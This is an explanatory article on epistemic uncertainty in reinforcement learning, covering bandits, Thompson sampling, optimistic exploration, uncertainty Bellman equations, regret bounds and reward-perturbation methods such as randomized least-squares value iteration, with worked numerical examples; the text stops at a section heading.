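# Epistemic uncertainty in reinforcement learning: exploring with learned noise in reward models, and the risks of miscalibrated uncertainty

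## What an uncertain agent knows and what it can do

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called a reward, for the results. It isn't given the right answers, and it learns mostly about the actions it takes. A program that settles on the first action that works may never discover a better one, while one that keeps trying everything wastes most of its time. Epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from lack of data or knowledge, can help the program avoid both failures by directing it towards actions it has little data on and away from those it has already found to be poor. One practical way to do this is to add noise to the program's reward predictions, with more noise where it has less data. If the size of the noise doesn't match the program's actual lack of knowledge,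 the program explores the wrong things or stops exploring too early.

### The parts of the agent

The agent is a program that, at each step, observes a state (for a robot, say, the position of its joints), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the reward as a deterministic or stochastic (random) function of the state and the action. A reward model is a learned function that predicts the reward for an action, a state or, where the agent is a language model, a piece of text. The agent fits the reward model to rewards it has already seen, so the model's predictions elsewhere are extrapolations.

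Reward measures only the immediate result of an action. A chess player who sacrifices a piece gets no reward at the time but may win the game because of it, so most agents also learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward that follows from a state and action. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

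One could learn values by waiting until the end of the task and adding up the rewards, but many methods do not wait. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, explain the alternative with a driver who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip home. Five minutes later the driver reaches the car, notices rain and expects 35 minutes more, which makes 40 in all. The driver can correct the first estimate on the spot, long before getting home (after 43 minutes, as it turns out). The rule is

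V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where s is the earlier state, s′ the next one, r the reward in between and α the step size. Here r is the five minutes already gone, V(s′) is 35 and γ is 1, so a step size of one half moves the estimate from 30 to 35. Learning an estimate from a later estimate in this way is bootstrapping.

But the 35 minutes was itself a guess. Any error in it carries over to the earlier estimate, and any doubt about it should too. For this reason, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, call value estimation fundamentally harder than ordinary regression. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) lists bootstrapping among the features of reinforcement learning that make accurate uncertainty estimates especially difficult. A reward model has an easier task because it learns from rewards the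 agent actually received.

### Two kinds of not knowing

Suppose an agent has two coins. It knows that the first is fair, but nobody has ever tossed the second, which might favour heads or tails to any degree. The agent should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% for both coins, even though it knows much less about the second.

The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome itself and remains however much data the agent gathers. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that one could watch a fair coin forever and never be more or less than 50% certain of the next toss. With the second coin, part of the uncertainty is epistemic, and more observations can reduce that part. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the first toss is 1/4 for either coin. For the fair coin, all of it is aleatoric. For the second coin,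 if every bias is equally likely, 1/6 is aleatoric on average and 1/12 is epistemic. If each coin then gives eight heads in ten tosses, the forecast of heads stays at 50% for the fair coin and moves to 75% for the second.

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Both have the same two possible answers, and the odds may feel the same, but a dictionary can settle the question about the word. They also grant a common Bayesian objection that an agent forced to decide right now has no use for the distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty, since a 50% chance leads to the same decision whatever its source. This seems right for a single forced decision, but it fails once the agent can wait, look something up or decide again later, and a reinforcement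 learning agent may decide again thousands of times.

The line between randomness and ignorance depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance. For that person, some of the randomness would count as ignorance instead. So a reward that looks noisy to an agent with a poor sensor may look predictable to one with a better sensor.

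A second complication matters more for exploration. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as uncertainty that more data reduces, but it is better understood as uncertainty that the *right* observations can reduce. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with a hidden bit and two sources of observations. The first source gives fair coin flips unrelated to the bit, and the second gives the bit itself. An agent learns nothing about the bit from a million observations of the first source, but one observation of the second reveals it. If only a small share of the observations comes from the second source, and those are noisy, the number of observations the agent needs grows in inverse proportion to that share. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data is gathered. This is an everyday problem for an agent that chooses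 its own data, because any action it never tries is like the second source, left unobserved.

The agent needs to represent what it does not know. The posterior is the probability distribution over possible reward functions after the agent has taken the data into account, and its width is the epistemic uncertainty. For the second coin, the reward function is one number, the chance of heads. Before any toss, the distribution is flat, with a standard deviation of 0.29. After eight heads in ten tosses, it has a peak, and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.12. After 800 heads in a thousand, it has fallen to 0.013.

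The width of an agent's uncertainty estimate can be wrong. A model is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches how often and how far it is wrong. If an agent gives a 90% confidence range for each reward, about nine in ten of those ranges should contain the true value. An estimate narrower than the data justify is underdispersed, and a wider one is overdispersed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish coverage that holds on average over all cases from coverage that holds for each particular case. An exploring agent needs something close to case-by-case coverage. Its average coverage could be very good because its ranges are right for familiar actions, which make up most of its data, while its ranges are very inaccurate for the unfamiliar actions where exploration happens.

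### Three agents at one slot machine

The simplest setting for an uncertain agent is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. The agent chooses among several arms, each pull gives a random reward, and no pull changes what the arms will give later. The agent doesn't have to estimate long-run value, so it needs only a reward model.

Suppose an agent can pull two arms, A and B. Its posterior for the average payout has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.05 for A, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3 for B. Assume that both posteriors are bell-shaped and independent, and that single payouts vary around each arm's average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of n pulls then has a standard deviation of 0.3/√n, so the agent knows about as much as if it had pulled A 36 times and B once.

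A greedy agent pulls A because A has the higher estimate. Pulling A gives it no information about B, so B's estimate stays at 0.5, and the agent switches only if A's estimate drops below that, a fall of two standard deviations. Yet B has about a 37% chance of being the better arm, since the difference between the two averages, B minus A, has mean −0.1 and standard deviation √(0.05² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.304.

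Thompson sampling means drawing one reward function from the posterior and acting as if it were true. Here the agent draws one number for A and one for B and pulls the arm with the larger number. A's number will nearly always be between 0.5 and 0.7, while B's could be almost anything from −0.1 to 1.1. The agent pulls B 37% of the time, which is exactly the probability that B is the better arm. Thompson sampling always picks each action with the probability that the action is best given the data so far, as Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. They trace the method to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. The agent draws a plausible *average* payout for each arm, and they warn against the common mistake of reading this as a single payout. If the agent drew single payouts, it would be acting on aleatoric noise, which does not shrink. In this example,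 it would keep pulling B about 41% of the time even after learning for certain that B is worse.

Optimism means choosing the action with the highest total of estimated value and a bonus that grows with uncertainty. With a bonus of one standard deviation, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.80, so the agent pulls B, with no randomness involved. Any bonus above 0.4 standard deviations leads to the same choice.

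What happens next depends on B. Suppose its payouts keep averaging 0.5, and hold A's posterior fixed for comparison:

| Further pulls of B | Standard deviation for B | Optimistic score of B | Chance that a Thompson sampler pulls B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 26% |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 19% |
| 35 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 8% |

After three pulls, B's optimistic score has fallen to match A's. A's score cannot go below 0.6 as long as its average payout doesn't drop, so this optimistic agent gives B at most eight more pulls. The Thompson sampler reduces its pulls of B more gradually. Textbook versions of optimism increase the bonus multiplier slowly over time, so that a run of bad luck cannot make the agent abandon a good arm permanently.

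Regret is the total reward an agent loses by not always taking the best action. If B's true average is 0.5, the optimistic agent loses 0.1 on each of its eight pulls, or 0.8 in total. If B's true average is 0.8, the greedy agent loses 0.2 on every pull, or 200 over a thousand pulls. The case for exploring rests on the difference between these losses, and it is weaker when few pulls remain or when a bad pull does serious harm.

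Russo and colleagues ran the comparison on three arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, using ten thousand simulations of a thousand pulls each. The greedy agent sometimes got stuck. If the worst arm gave a reward on its first two pulls, its estimate rose above the untried arms' 0.5, and the agent kept pulling it. The greedy agent's average regret per pull never went to zero, while the Thompson sampler's did.

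Plain randomness also makes a greedy agent explore, but it doesn't direct trials to the arms that might be best. Russo and colleagues give the example of an agent that has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with two successes. An agent that explores by picking arms at random tries the second arm as often as the third, although the second has almost no chance of being best. A Thompson sampler picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It avoids the second arm but still tries the third because its noise is large only where it has little data.

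These examples favor both rules because a bandit this small has an exact posterior that is easy to compute, and a neural network does not. Diaz-Bone and colleagues still treat optimism and Thompson sampling as the guiding principles, but they attribute much of the difficulty to getting reliable uncertainty estimates from deep networks, particularly when exploration has to stay consistent over many steps.

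### Exploring, avoiding and asking

Besides exploring, an uncertain agent can avoid what it does not know or ask about it. Avoiding usually means pessimism, where the agent chooses actions by their estimated value minus a penalty that grows with uncertainty. With a penalty of one standard deviation, A scores 0.55 and B only 0.20, so the agent stays with A. The agent could instead ask a person or some other source before acting. With a thousand pulls to go, an exact answer about B's average would be worth up to about 76 units of reward, compared with pulling A throughout.

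All of these are in use. *UBP2* (2026), a paper on planning for agents that learn rewards from human preferences, describes RUNE, which adds uncertainty about the reward as an exploration bonus. Another method, MOPO, learns how its environment behaves and subtracts a penalty from the reward where its predictions are uncertain. UNISafe uses the same sort of uncertainty to build a safety filter. The methods measure uncertainty about different parts of the model, but each needs a number that is high where the agent lacks knowledge and low elsewhere.

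All three responses rely on the same estimate, so an error in it affects all of them. Suppose the agent in the example wrongly puts B's standard deviation at 0.05. The optimistic agent scores B at 0.55 and A at 0.65, so it doesn't try B. The pessimistic agent's margin against B shrinks from 0.35 to 0.10, so it would choose B if B's estimated reward were slightly higher. The value of asking about B falls from 76 units to less than half a unit.

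Because the agent's uncertainty estimate affects when it explores, holds back or asks, the builder first has to produce an estimate that shrinks at the right rate as the agent gets more data, and then choose how the agent acts on it. After that, the builder has to test the estimate against the errors the agent actually makes and protect it from tampering, since anyone who can change this one number can change the agent's behavior.

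## Deciding whether exploration should follow uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate takes work to build and can be wrong, so the first question is whether a task needs one. Most agents explore without one by acting on their best estimates and adding some randomness to their choice of action, which researchers call dithering. The most common version is ε-greedy exploration, where the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Another version gives the agent an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping its choices random.

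Dithering wastes trials on actions known to be bad, as in the earlier example with three arms, and very rarely produces a long run of correct moves by chance. Following uncertainty can avoid both problems, but estimating uncertainty takes computation and tuning, and the estimate draws the agent towards whatever is unfamiliar, useful or not. The better choice depends mostly on the task.

### Twenty correct moves in a row

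*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a task on which dithering performs about as badly as possible. A boat starts in the top left corner of a square grid, here 20 cells by 20. At each step it drops one row and moves left or right, so an episode (one run from start to finish) lasts 20 steps. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. The two are equally likely, and the contents never change. The agent opens the chest only if it moves right all 20 times, and each move right reduces its total reward by 0.0005. The agent has two actions, and the one that moves the boat right differs from cell to cell.

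An agent that flips a coin at every step opens the chest with probability (1/2)^20, or about once in 1.05 million episodes. If an episode takes a robot one minute, that is two years of nonstop trials. An ε-greedy agent does worse. The chest's average reward is zero and the trip there carries a penalty, so once the agent has learned what its buttons do, it estimates that going left is better. With ε at 0.1, it moves right on only 5% of steps and makes 20 such moves in a row about once in 10^26 episodes. A purely greedy agent is unlikely ever to learn what the chest holds.

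An optimistic agent assumes the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise. It moves right wherever it knows the correct button and guesses elsewhere. A wrong guess keeps it from reaching the chest in that episode but reveals the correct button, so the agent gets at least one cell further each time and opens the chest within about 20 episodes. A Thompson sampling agent draws one complete guess about the task before each episode and acts on it for all 20 steps. Half of its guesses include treasure, and in those episodes it behaves like the optimistic agent, so it should need at most about 40 episodes on average.

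The agent has to keep the same randomly drawn guess for the whole episode. If it drew a new one at every step, it would guess that the chest held treasure on half of its steps and move toward it, then guess that it held a bomb on the other half and move away. Even after learning what every button does, it would reach the chest only once in 1.05 million episodes, no better than the coin flipper.

Osband and colleagues use the term deep exploration for choosing an action because of what it will let the agent learn several steps later. Each step added to the task doubles the number of episodes the coin flipper needs, but adds only one or two for an agent that explores deeply. Osband and colleagues designed the task to show this difference, so it isn't evidence of how common such tasks are.

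### Carrying uncertainty back to earlier states

An agent that uses uncertainty can still fail here if it explores only when the very next step will teach it something. Once it has learned what both buttons do in the first cell, moving right from there again lowers its reward by 0.0005 and teaches it nothing immediately. So it stops going right, even though it still doesn't know what is in the chest.

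To avoid this, the agent has to account for its uncertainty about the chest when it chooses a move in the first cell. *Epistemic Bellman Operators* (van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith, 2025) traces the problem to bootstrapping, which makes the uncertainty about each state depend on the uncertainty about the states after it.

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, give a rule for doing this:

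u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) u(s′, a′)

Here u(s, a) is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the value of taking action a in state s, and ν(s, a) is the local uncertainty about the immediate reward and the next state. P(s′ | s, a) is the expected probability of landing in s′, and π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the policy then takes action a′. The sum over all next states and actions is the average uncertainty at the next step. The discount factor γ is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

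Suppose the chest is in the last of three cells in a row, γ is 1 and the policy always moves right. The agent knows where each move leads, so it is uncertain only about rewards. The reward variance is 0.01 for the first cell, 0.04 for the second and 1 for the chest, which gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Calculated backwards from the chest, u is 1 for the third cell, 0.04 + 1 = 1.04 for the second and 0.01 + 1.04 = 1.05 for the first. The first cell's own reward is almost certain, but nearly all of its u comes from uncertainty about the chest.

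The equation is exact in this case, but it overestimates the variance when moves are unreliable. Suppose the move from the second cell to the third works half the time and otherwise ends the episode. The equation gives the second cell a variance of 0.04 + ½ × 1 = 0.54. The true variance is 0.04 + ¼ × 1 = 0.29, because the chest contributes only half its worth to that cell's value, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four.

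| Cell | Variance of its own reward | u with reliable moves | u with the unreliable move | True variance with the unreliable move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, correct the local term and keep the form of the equation. They subtract the part of the variance that comes from randomness in where the agent lands. In the example, this reduces the second cell's local uncertainty by 0.25, to −0.21. Although this value is negative, adding it to 0.5 gives the correct 0.29. In their own small example, the true variance is 15.7, while a version of the equation that other researchers had already tightened gives 21.3, about 36% too high. The correction is exact only if the agent never revisits a state within an episode and its beliefs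 about different states' transitions are independent.

An agent makes a larger error when it adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward at every step, because this sums standard deviations instead of variances. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that leads to one uncertain reward with an action that leads to a chain of H small ones whose total is equally uncertain. The bonuses along the chain add up to √H times the correct amount, so the agent has to try the chain H times as often before the two bonuses are equal. In their simulation with H = 10, the chain was the worse choice, and the agent with the summed bonus took far longer to learn this than one using the uncertainty Bellman equation.

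None of this is exact with neural networks. O'Donoghue and colleagues replaced ε-greedy exploration in DQN, an early deep learning agent for Atari games, with Thompson sampling based on their equation. Scores improved on 51 of 57 games, and the median score rose from 79% to 126% of a human expert's in the better of two versions. But they call the method a heuristic because the agent revisits states, its policy keeps changing, and it can only approximate the local uncertainty.

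Luis and colleagues report a similar problem in a longer paper, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023). The theoretically correct local signal was often around 0.001, too small for a network to learn from easily, so they used the disagreement among several value networks instead, which again overestimates the variance. That version beat the alternatives on four of six simulated control tasks, which supports carrying uncertainty backwards but not the exact correction.

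The agent keeps updating one uncertain estimate from another, so the calculation may also fail to converge. Van der Vaart and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of methods, repeated updates on fixed data converge to the same distribution from any starting point. That distribution can still be wrong. They show that the Thompson sampling version tends to overestimate values, and they propose using two independent draws to reduce the error.

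### What the regret bounds guarantee

Regret theory extends the result from the grid to tasks in general. Osband and colleagues study an agent that draws one value function per episode, by fitting its values to data with added noise. They prove that its expected regret after L episodes is at most of the order of

H √(S A H L)

where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Since regret grows with the square root of L, the average loss per episode halves each time the agent plays four times as many episodes. Nothing in the bound grows like 2^H.

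No agent can guarantee better than about H √(S A L), which is smaller than the bound from Osband and colleagues by a factor of √H. They point out that the comparison is loose, because their bound is an average over tasks drawn from a prior, while the lower limit is for the hardest task. Their proof also requires the agent to store a separate value for every state and action, which rules out neural networks.

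Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, come closer to the limit with an agent that blends its reward estimate with its uncertainty:

r̃ = (1 − p) r + p E, with p = E / E_max

Here r is the estimated reward, E is the epistemic uncertainty about the reward and the next state, and E_max is the largest possible value of E. Suppose r is 0.6, E is 0.8 and E_max is 1. The blended reward is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.76, while an ordinary bonus would give 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. An error of 0.5 in the reward estimate would change the ordinary total by 0.5 but the blended reward by only 0.1. The agent therefore gives little weight to reward estimates that are highly uncertain.

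Uncertainty raises the blended reward only when E is larger than r. If E falls to 0.1 in this example, the blended reward is 0.55, slightly less than with no uncertainty. The builder therefore has to scale E properly, and Ma and Lee's theorems depend on a suitable scaling factor.

After T steps, their agent's regret is at most of the order of √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1 − γ)². The first term matches the best any method can achieve, and the second is regret from early learning that does not grow with T. They also bound the number of steps on which the agent falls short of the best policy by more than a chosen margin, and this bound is nearly the best possible when the margin is small. They believe this is the first such result for an agent that learns from continuous interaction, without a simulator it can query at will.

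The regret bound is near-optimal only once T reaches about S³A/(1 − γ). For the 20-by-20 grid, with 400 states, two actions and γ = 0.95, that is 2.56 billion steps, or 128 million episodes. An agent choosing actions by coin flip would have found the chest more than a hundred times by then. The theorem is good evidence that the agent doesn't get stuck in the long run, but it provides little evidence about the first few hundred episodes.

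Whether exploration should follow uncertainty also depends on the prior. Ma and Lee assume finite numbers of states and actions, bounded rewards, and a prior under which uncertainty shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. They also construct a two-armed bandit with a prior that gives a wrong estimate too little uncertainty, and there the agent is likely to keep pulling the worse arm forever. The overconfident agent that never tried arm B failed in the same way.

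In experiments with EUBRL, using an exploration bonus mattered more than using the newest one. On a task made of two loops, an agent that planned on its average beliefs with no bonus earned 233, an older bonus method earned 386 and EUBRL earned 395. On a five-state chain, EUBRL earned 3,473 and the best earlier method 3,465, a difference smaller than the standard error. EUBRL's lead over earlier methods grew on large grids with random rewards and unreliable moves, where its more exploratory version solved the task in every run.

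Thompson sampling did worse on these grids than expected from the simple argument about 40 episodes. Ma and Lee found that it scaled worse with grid size than the better optimistic methods, and Luis and colleagues found the same. Ma and Lee suspect that it draws new guesses too often, which causes unnecessary exploration when the agent has nearly finished learning.

### Where random actions are enough

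Many tasks are much easier than the grid. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, collected 155 deterministic tasks, including Atari games, levels from other video games and small grid worlds. For each task, they calculated how much reward an agent would earn on average if it took a given action and then acted at random. In 104 of the tasks, always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal.

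PPO, a popular algorithm that explores with random actions, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. This is because an agent can tell a good move from a bad one by acting randomly if random play earns more after the good move.

They limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, partly to keep the calculations manageable, so the share could be lower for full-length games. Randomness in the task seems to make little difference. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25% chance at each step that the previous action repeats. The same simple rule still earned at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of the tasks.

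They measure difficulty by the effective horizon, which is the smallest value, over all k, of

k + log_A(1/Δ²)

A is the number of actions, and k is the number of steps, including the current one, that the agent has to plan carefully before it can assume random play. Δ is the smallest gap across all states between the best action and the next best when the agent judges them this way. The number of trials grows exponentially with this figure instead of with the full length of the task.

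A simplified chain shows how much the rewards matter. Suppose a wrong move ends the episode and 20 correct moves earn a reward of 1 at the end. With k = 1, random play after a correct first move succeeds only once in 524,288 attempts, so the gap is tiny. The best choice is k = 20, which gives an effective horizon of 20. If each correct move instead earns 0.05, for the same total of 1, the smallest gap with k = 1 is 0.05, and the effective horizon falls to 1 + log₂(400), or about 9.6. The exponential part of the trial count drops from about a million to 800, without any estimate of uncertainty.

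Exploration bonuses can do harm in easy tasks. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several bonuses on the same Atari agent, a stronger successor to DQN, and trained each version on 200 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, ε-greedy exploration did poorly, while the bonus methods consistently reached 2,500 points and one reached 5,000. But on five of six games considered hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. On easier games, they mostly made no difference or lowered the score.

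These agents are old, but the reason still applies. Most such bonuses reward novelty, meaning states that the agent has rarely seen or cannot predict well, and a new state may not lead to any reward. A bonus based on uncertainty about value directs exploration better because it excludes uncertainty that doesn't affect future reward.

An option that needs less computation is to hold each random action for several steps. In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020), this improved scores on hard Atari games with little or no loss on the others. Novelty bonuses often did better on the hard games but lowered scores considerably on the others. Holding an action helps when useful behavior is repetitive. If one button always moved the agent right in the grid, a single random choice held for 20 steps would reach the chest half the time. Holding an action doesn't help in the version by Osband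 and colleagues, where the correct button keeps changing.

More recent evidence favors following uncertainty in tasks where plentiful rewards lead the agent to get stuck. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested a simulated ant rewarded for moving towards a goal behind a wall, and a robot arm rewarded for lifting an object but given no guidance about where to put it. Their optimistic agent, DEVOTE, earned more reward on both tasks than an agent with the same underlying learning algorithm that explored only through an entropy bonus.

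The other methods were less consistent. In tests without any task reward, a novelty bonus helped on the grid and with a simulated running robot but failed in a maze. Thompson sampling helped in the maze but hardly anywhere else. Neural networks' estimates of value uncertainty can fail in several ways, so using them does not guarantee better exploration than acting at random.

### Testing a task before choosing

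A builder can measure how sparse the rewards are by letting the agent act at random for a thousand episodes and counting the episodes that earn a useful reward. If none does, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, and an agent that explores by dithering will have very little to learn from. If 50 do, ε-greedy exploration is a sensible place to start. The count can mislead when frequent rewards lead the agent the wrong way, as with the ant and the wall, so the builder should also check that the early rewards lead towards the goal.

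The length of the task matters less than how far ahead the agent has to look. To estimate this, the builder can take a few states where a good action is known, try each action there, continue at random and average the results. If the good action has the highest average, random exploration will probably work. If not, the builder can try sequences of two or three actions before the random play begins. In the original grid, this test favors the wrong action at first, because the 0.0005 penalty for one move right is larger than the expected reward from the tiny chance that random play reaches the treasure.

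The decision also depends on how long a trial takes and how much damage it can do. In a simulator that runs a thousand episodes per second, the coin flipper's 1.05 million episodes on the 20-step grid take about 17 minutes, so an uncertainty estimate might not be justified. With 40 steps, the same simulator would need about 35 years. On a physical robot, 20 steps are already too many. The extra computation for an uncertainty estimate is often small by comparison. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that theirs slowed the agent by only about 10%. Where a bad trial can cause real damage, however, needing fewer trials is not a sufficient reason to seek out unfamiliar actions.

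Finally, the builder needs to know whether the uncertainty estimate is good enough to follow. One check is to run the agent on the grid with 10, 20 and 40 steps. If the number of episodes it needs roughly doubles each time, the agent is exploring deeply, but if the number doubles with every added step, the agent is doing no better than choosing actions at random. Another check is to compare the estimate in states the agent has visited often with that in states it has rarely or never seen, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues did. The last check is to compare the agent with ε-greedy exploration on the real task, using the same learning algorithm and the same number of steps. If the agent that follows uncertainty doesn't do better, the builder should keep the random actions.

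## Adding noise to rewards so that it fades with data

An agent can let uncertainty guide its exploration without calculating that uncertainty. In reward perturbation, the agent adds random noise to its stored rewards, fits its model to the altered rewards and acts on the result. The noise averages out more where the agent has more rewards, so the predictions vary most from one fit to the next where it has the least data. In simple cases, their spread exactly matches that of the posterior.

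### One arm

Suppose an agent doesn't know the average payout θ of an arm. Its prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each payout equals θ plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. After n payouts y₁ to yₙ, Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior with mean (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1). The 1 added to n comes from the prior, which has the same effect as one additional payout of 0.

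A Thompson sampler needs a random draw from this posterior. Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, reviews a way to get one using only a least-squares fit:

1. Add a separate random number wᵢ, with mean 0 and variance 1, to each stored payout.
2. Draw a random starting guess g from the prior.
3. Choose the estimate that minimizes the sum of (estimate − yᵢ − wᵢ)² over all payouts, plus (estimate − g)².

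The solution is the average of n + 1 numbers:

estimate = [ (y₁ + w₁) + … + (yₙ + wₙ) + g ] / (n + 1)

The payouts are fixed, so the only random parts are the n added numbers and g. These n + 1 numbers are independent and each has variance 1, so their sum has variance n + 1. Dividing the sum by n + 1 divides its variance by (n + 1)², which leaves 1/(n + 1). The numbers all have mean 0, so the estimate's mean is also correct, and the estimate is an exact draw from the posterior.

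Suppose the first three payouts are 0.9, 0.2 and 1.3. Without noise, the estimate is 2.4/4 = 0.6. If the agent adds 0.5, −1.1 and 0.3 to the payouts and its starting guess is 0.7, the estimate is 2.8/4 = 0.7. If the agent repeats this with new random numbers, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, but it falls to 0.1 after 99 payouts.

The starting guess matters most for arms with little data. With g fixed at 0, the variance would be n/(n + 1)², which is almost right after 99 pulls but zero for an arm the agent has never tried.

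The builder still has to choose the size of the noise. If real payouts have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1, the spread will shrink at the right rate but stay more than three times too wide. Osband and colleagues describe an alternative, the statistical bootstrap, which is unrelated to bootstrapping in value learning. The agent draws a random sample of its stored data, with repeats allowed, and fits its model to that sample. This method needs no noise setting and adapts to states where rewards vary more. But resampling a single payout always returns the same payout, so for an arm with one pull, all the variation has to come from the starting guess.

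### Actions that share features

A reward model usually has to predict rewards for actions the agent has never tried. In linear regression, a list of numbers x, called features, describes each action, and the model predicts the reward by multiplying the features by learned weights and adding up the results. If the rewards have noise variance v and each weight has prior variance λ, the posterior covariance of the weights is

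C = (XᵀX/v + I/λ)⁻¹

where X has one row of features for each observation and I is the identity matrix.

The procedure is the same as for one arm, except that the starting guess g is now a list of weights. Osband and colleagues show that the result is again an exact draw from the posterior. If y is the list of observed rewards and z the list of added random numbers, the fitted weights are C[Xᵀ(y + z)/v + g/λ]. The term Xᵀz/v has covariance XᵀX/v, and g/λ has covariance I/λ. These covariances sum to C⁻¹, so the covariance of the fitted weights is C C⁻¹ C = C.

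Suppose v and λ are both 1 and each action has two features. The agent has tried only the action with features (1, 0), 99 times. Its prediction for that action has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 1 for an untried action with features (0, 1). For another untried action with features (0.8, 0.6), the variance is 0.64 × 0.01 + 0.36 × 1 ≈ 0.37, so the standard deviation is about 0.6. The agent gets this behavior by refitting the model to noisy rewards, without calculating C.

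### Randomized least-squares value iteration

*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) extends the idea to tasks with many steps, in a method named randomized least-squares value iteration, or RLSVI. In Russo's version, the agent keeps a table with a value for every state and action at each step of the episode. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It copies its stored data and adds a new random number to every reward in the copy.
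2. It draws a random starting guess for every value in the table.
3. It fits the values at the last step to the altered rewards from that step.
4. It moves back one step and fits the values there to new targets. Each target is the altered reward plus the highest value it has just fitted for the state that followed.
5. It repeats this until it reaches the first step.

The agent then takes the action with the highest value at every step of the episode and stores the true rewards it receives.

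If each random number has variance β, a state-action pair visited n times gets its own noise with variance β/(n + 1). It also receives noise from later states through the targets in step 4. So a state the agent has visited thousands of times adds almost no noise but still passes on the noise from an unexplored state further ahead. On the 20-step grid, a high random guess about the chest can therefore make the boat go right from the first cell.

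In the version by Osband and colleagues, every fit uses the same pool of data, so the agent must reuse the same random numbers in all the fits before an episode. If a plan passes through one uncertain step four times and the agent has misjudged the reward there, it makes the same error four times, so the noise in the total reward should be four times as large as for a single pass. With new random numbers for each fit, high and low draws would partly cancel, and the noise would be only twice as large.

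The match with the posterior is no longer exact. Russo points out that a value function doesn't specify how likely any observation is, so Bayes' rule isn't even well defined for an agent that models only values. Instead, he proves that each randomized value function has a significant chance of being optimistic. From this he derives a limit on regret after K episodes, for any task with rewards between 0 and 1, of the order of

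H³ S^1.5 √(AK)

with H steps, S states and A actions. Unlike the average-case bound by Osband and colleagues, this one covers the worst case. *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2020) reduces it by a factor of √(HS) with a variant that clips the values and adds a warm-up phase.

The noise in these proofs is far too large to use. Russo sets β in episode k to ½SH³ log(2HSAk). For a task the size of the 20-by-20 grid, that is about 16.6 million in the first episode. The agent would add noise with a standard deviation of about 4,000 to rewards no larger than 1, and it would have to visit a state about 16.6 million times to bring that down to 1. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives SH³ as a common choice for the order of β. The theorems are good evidence that noise should shrink with the number of visits, but the builder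 has to find its starting size by experiment.

*Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private* (2026) proves that the noise used for exploration also limits how much the agent's behavior can reveal about one user's rewards, without weakening the regret bounds.

### Enough noise to undo bad luck

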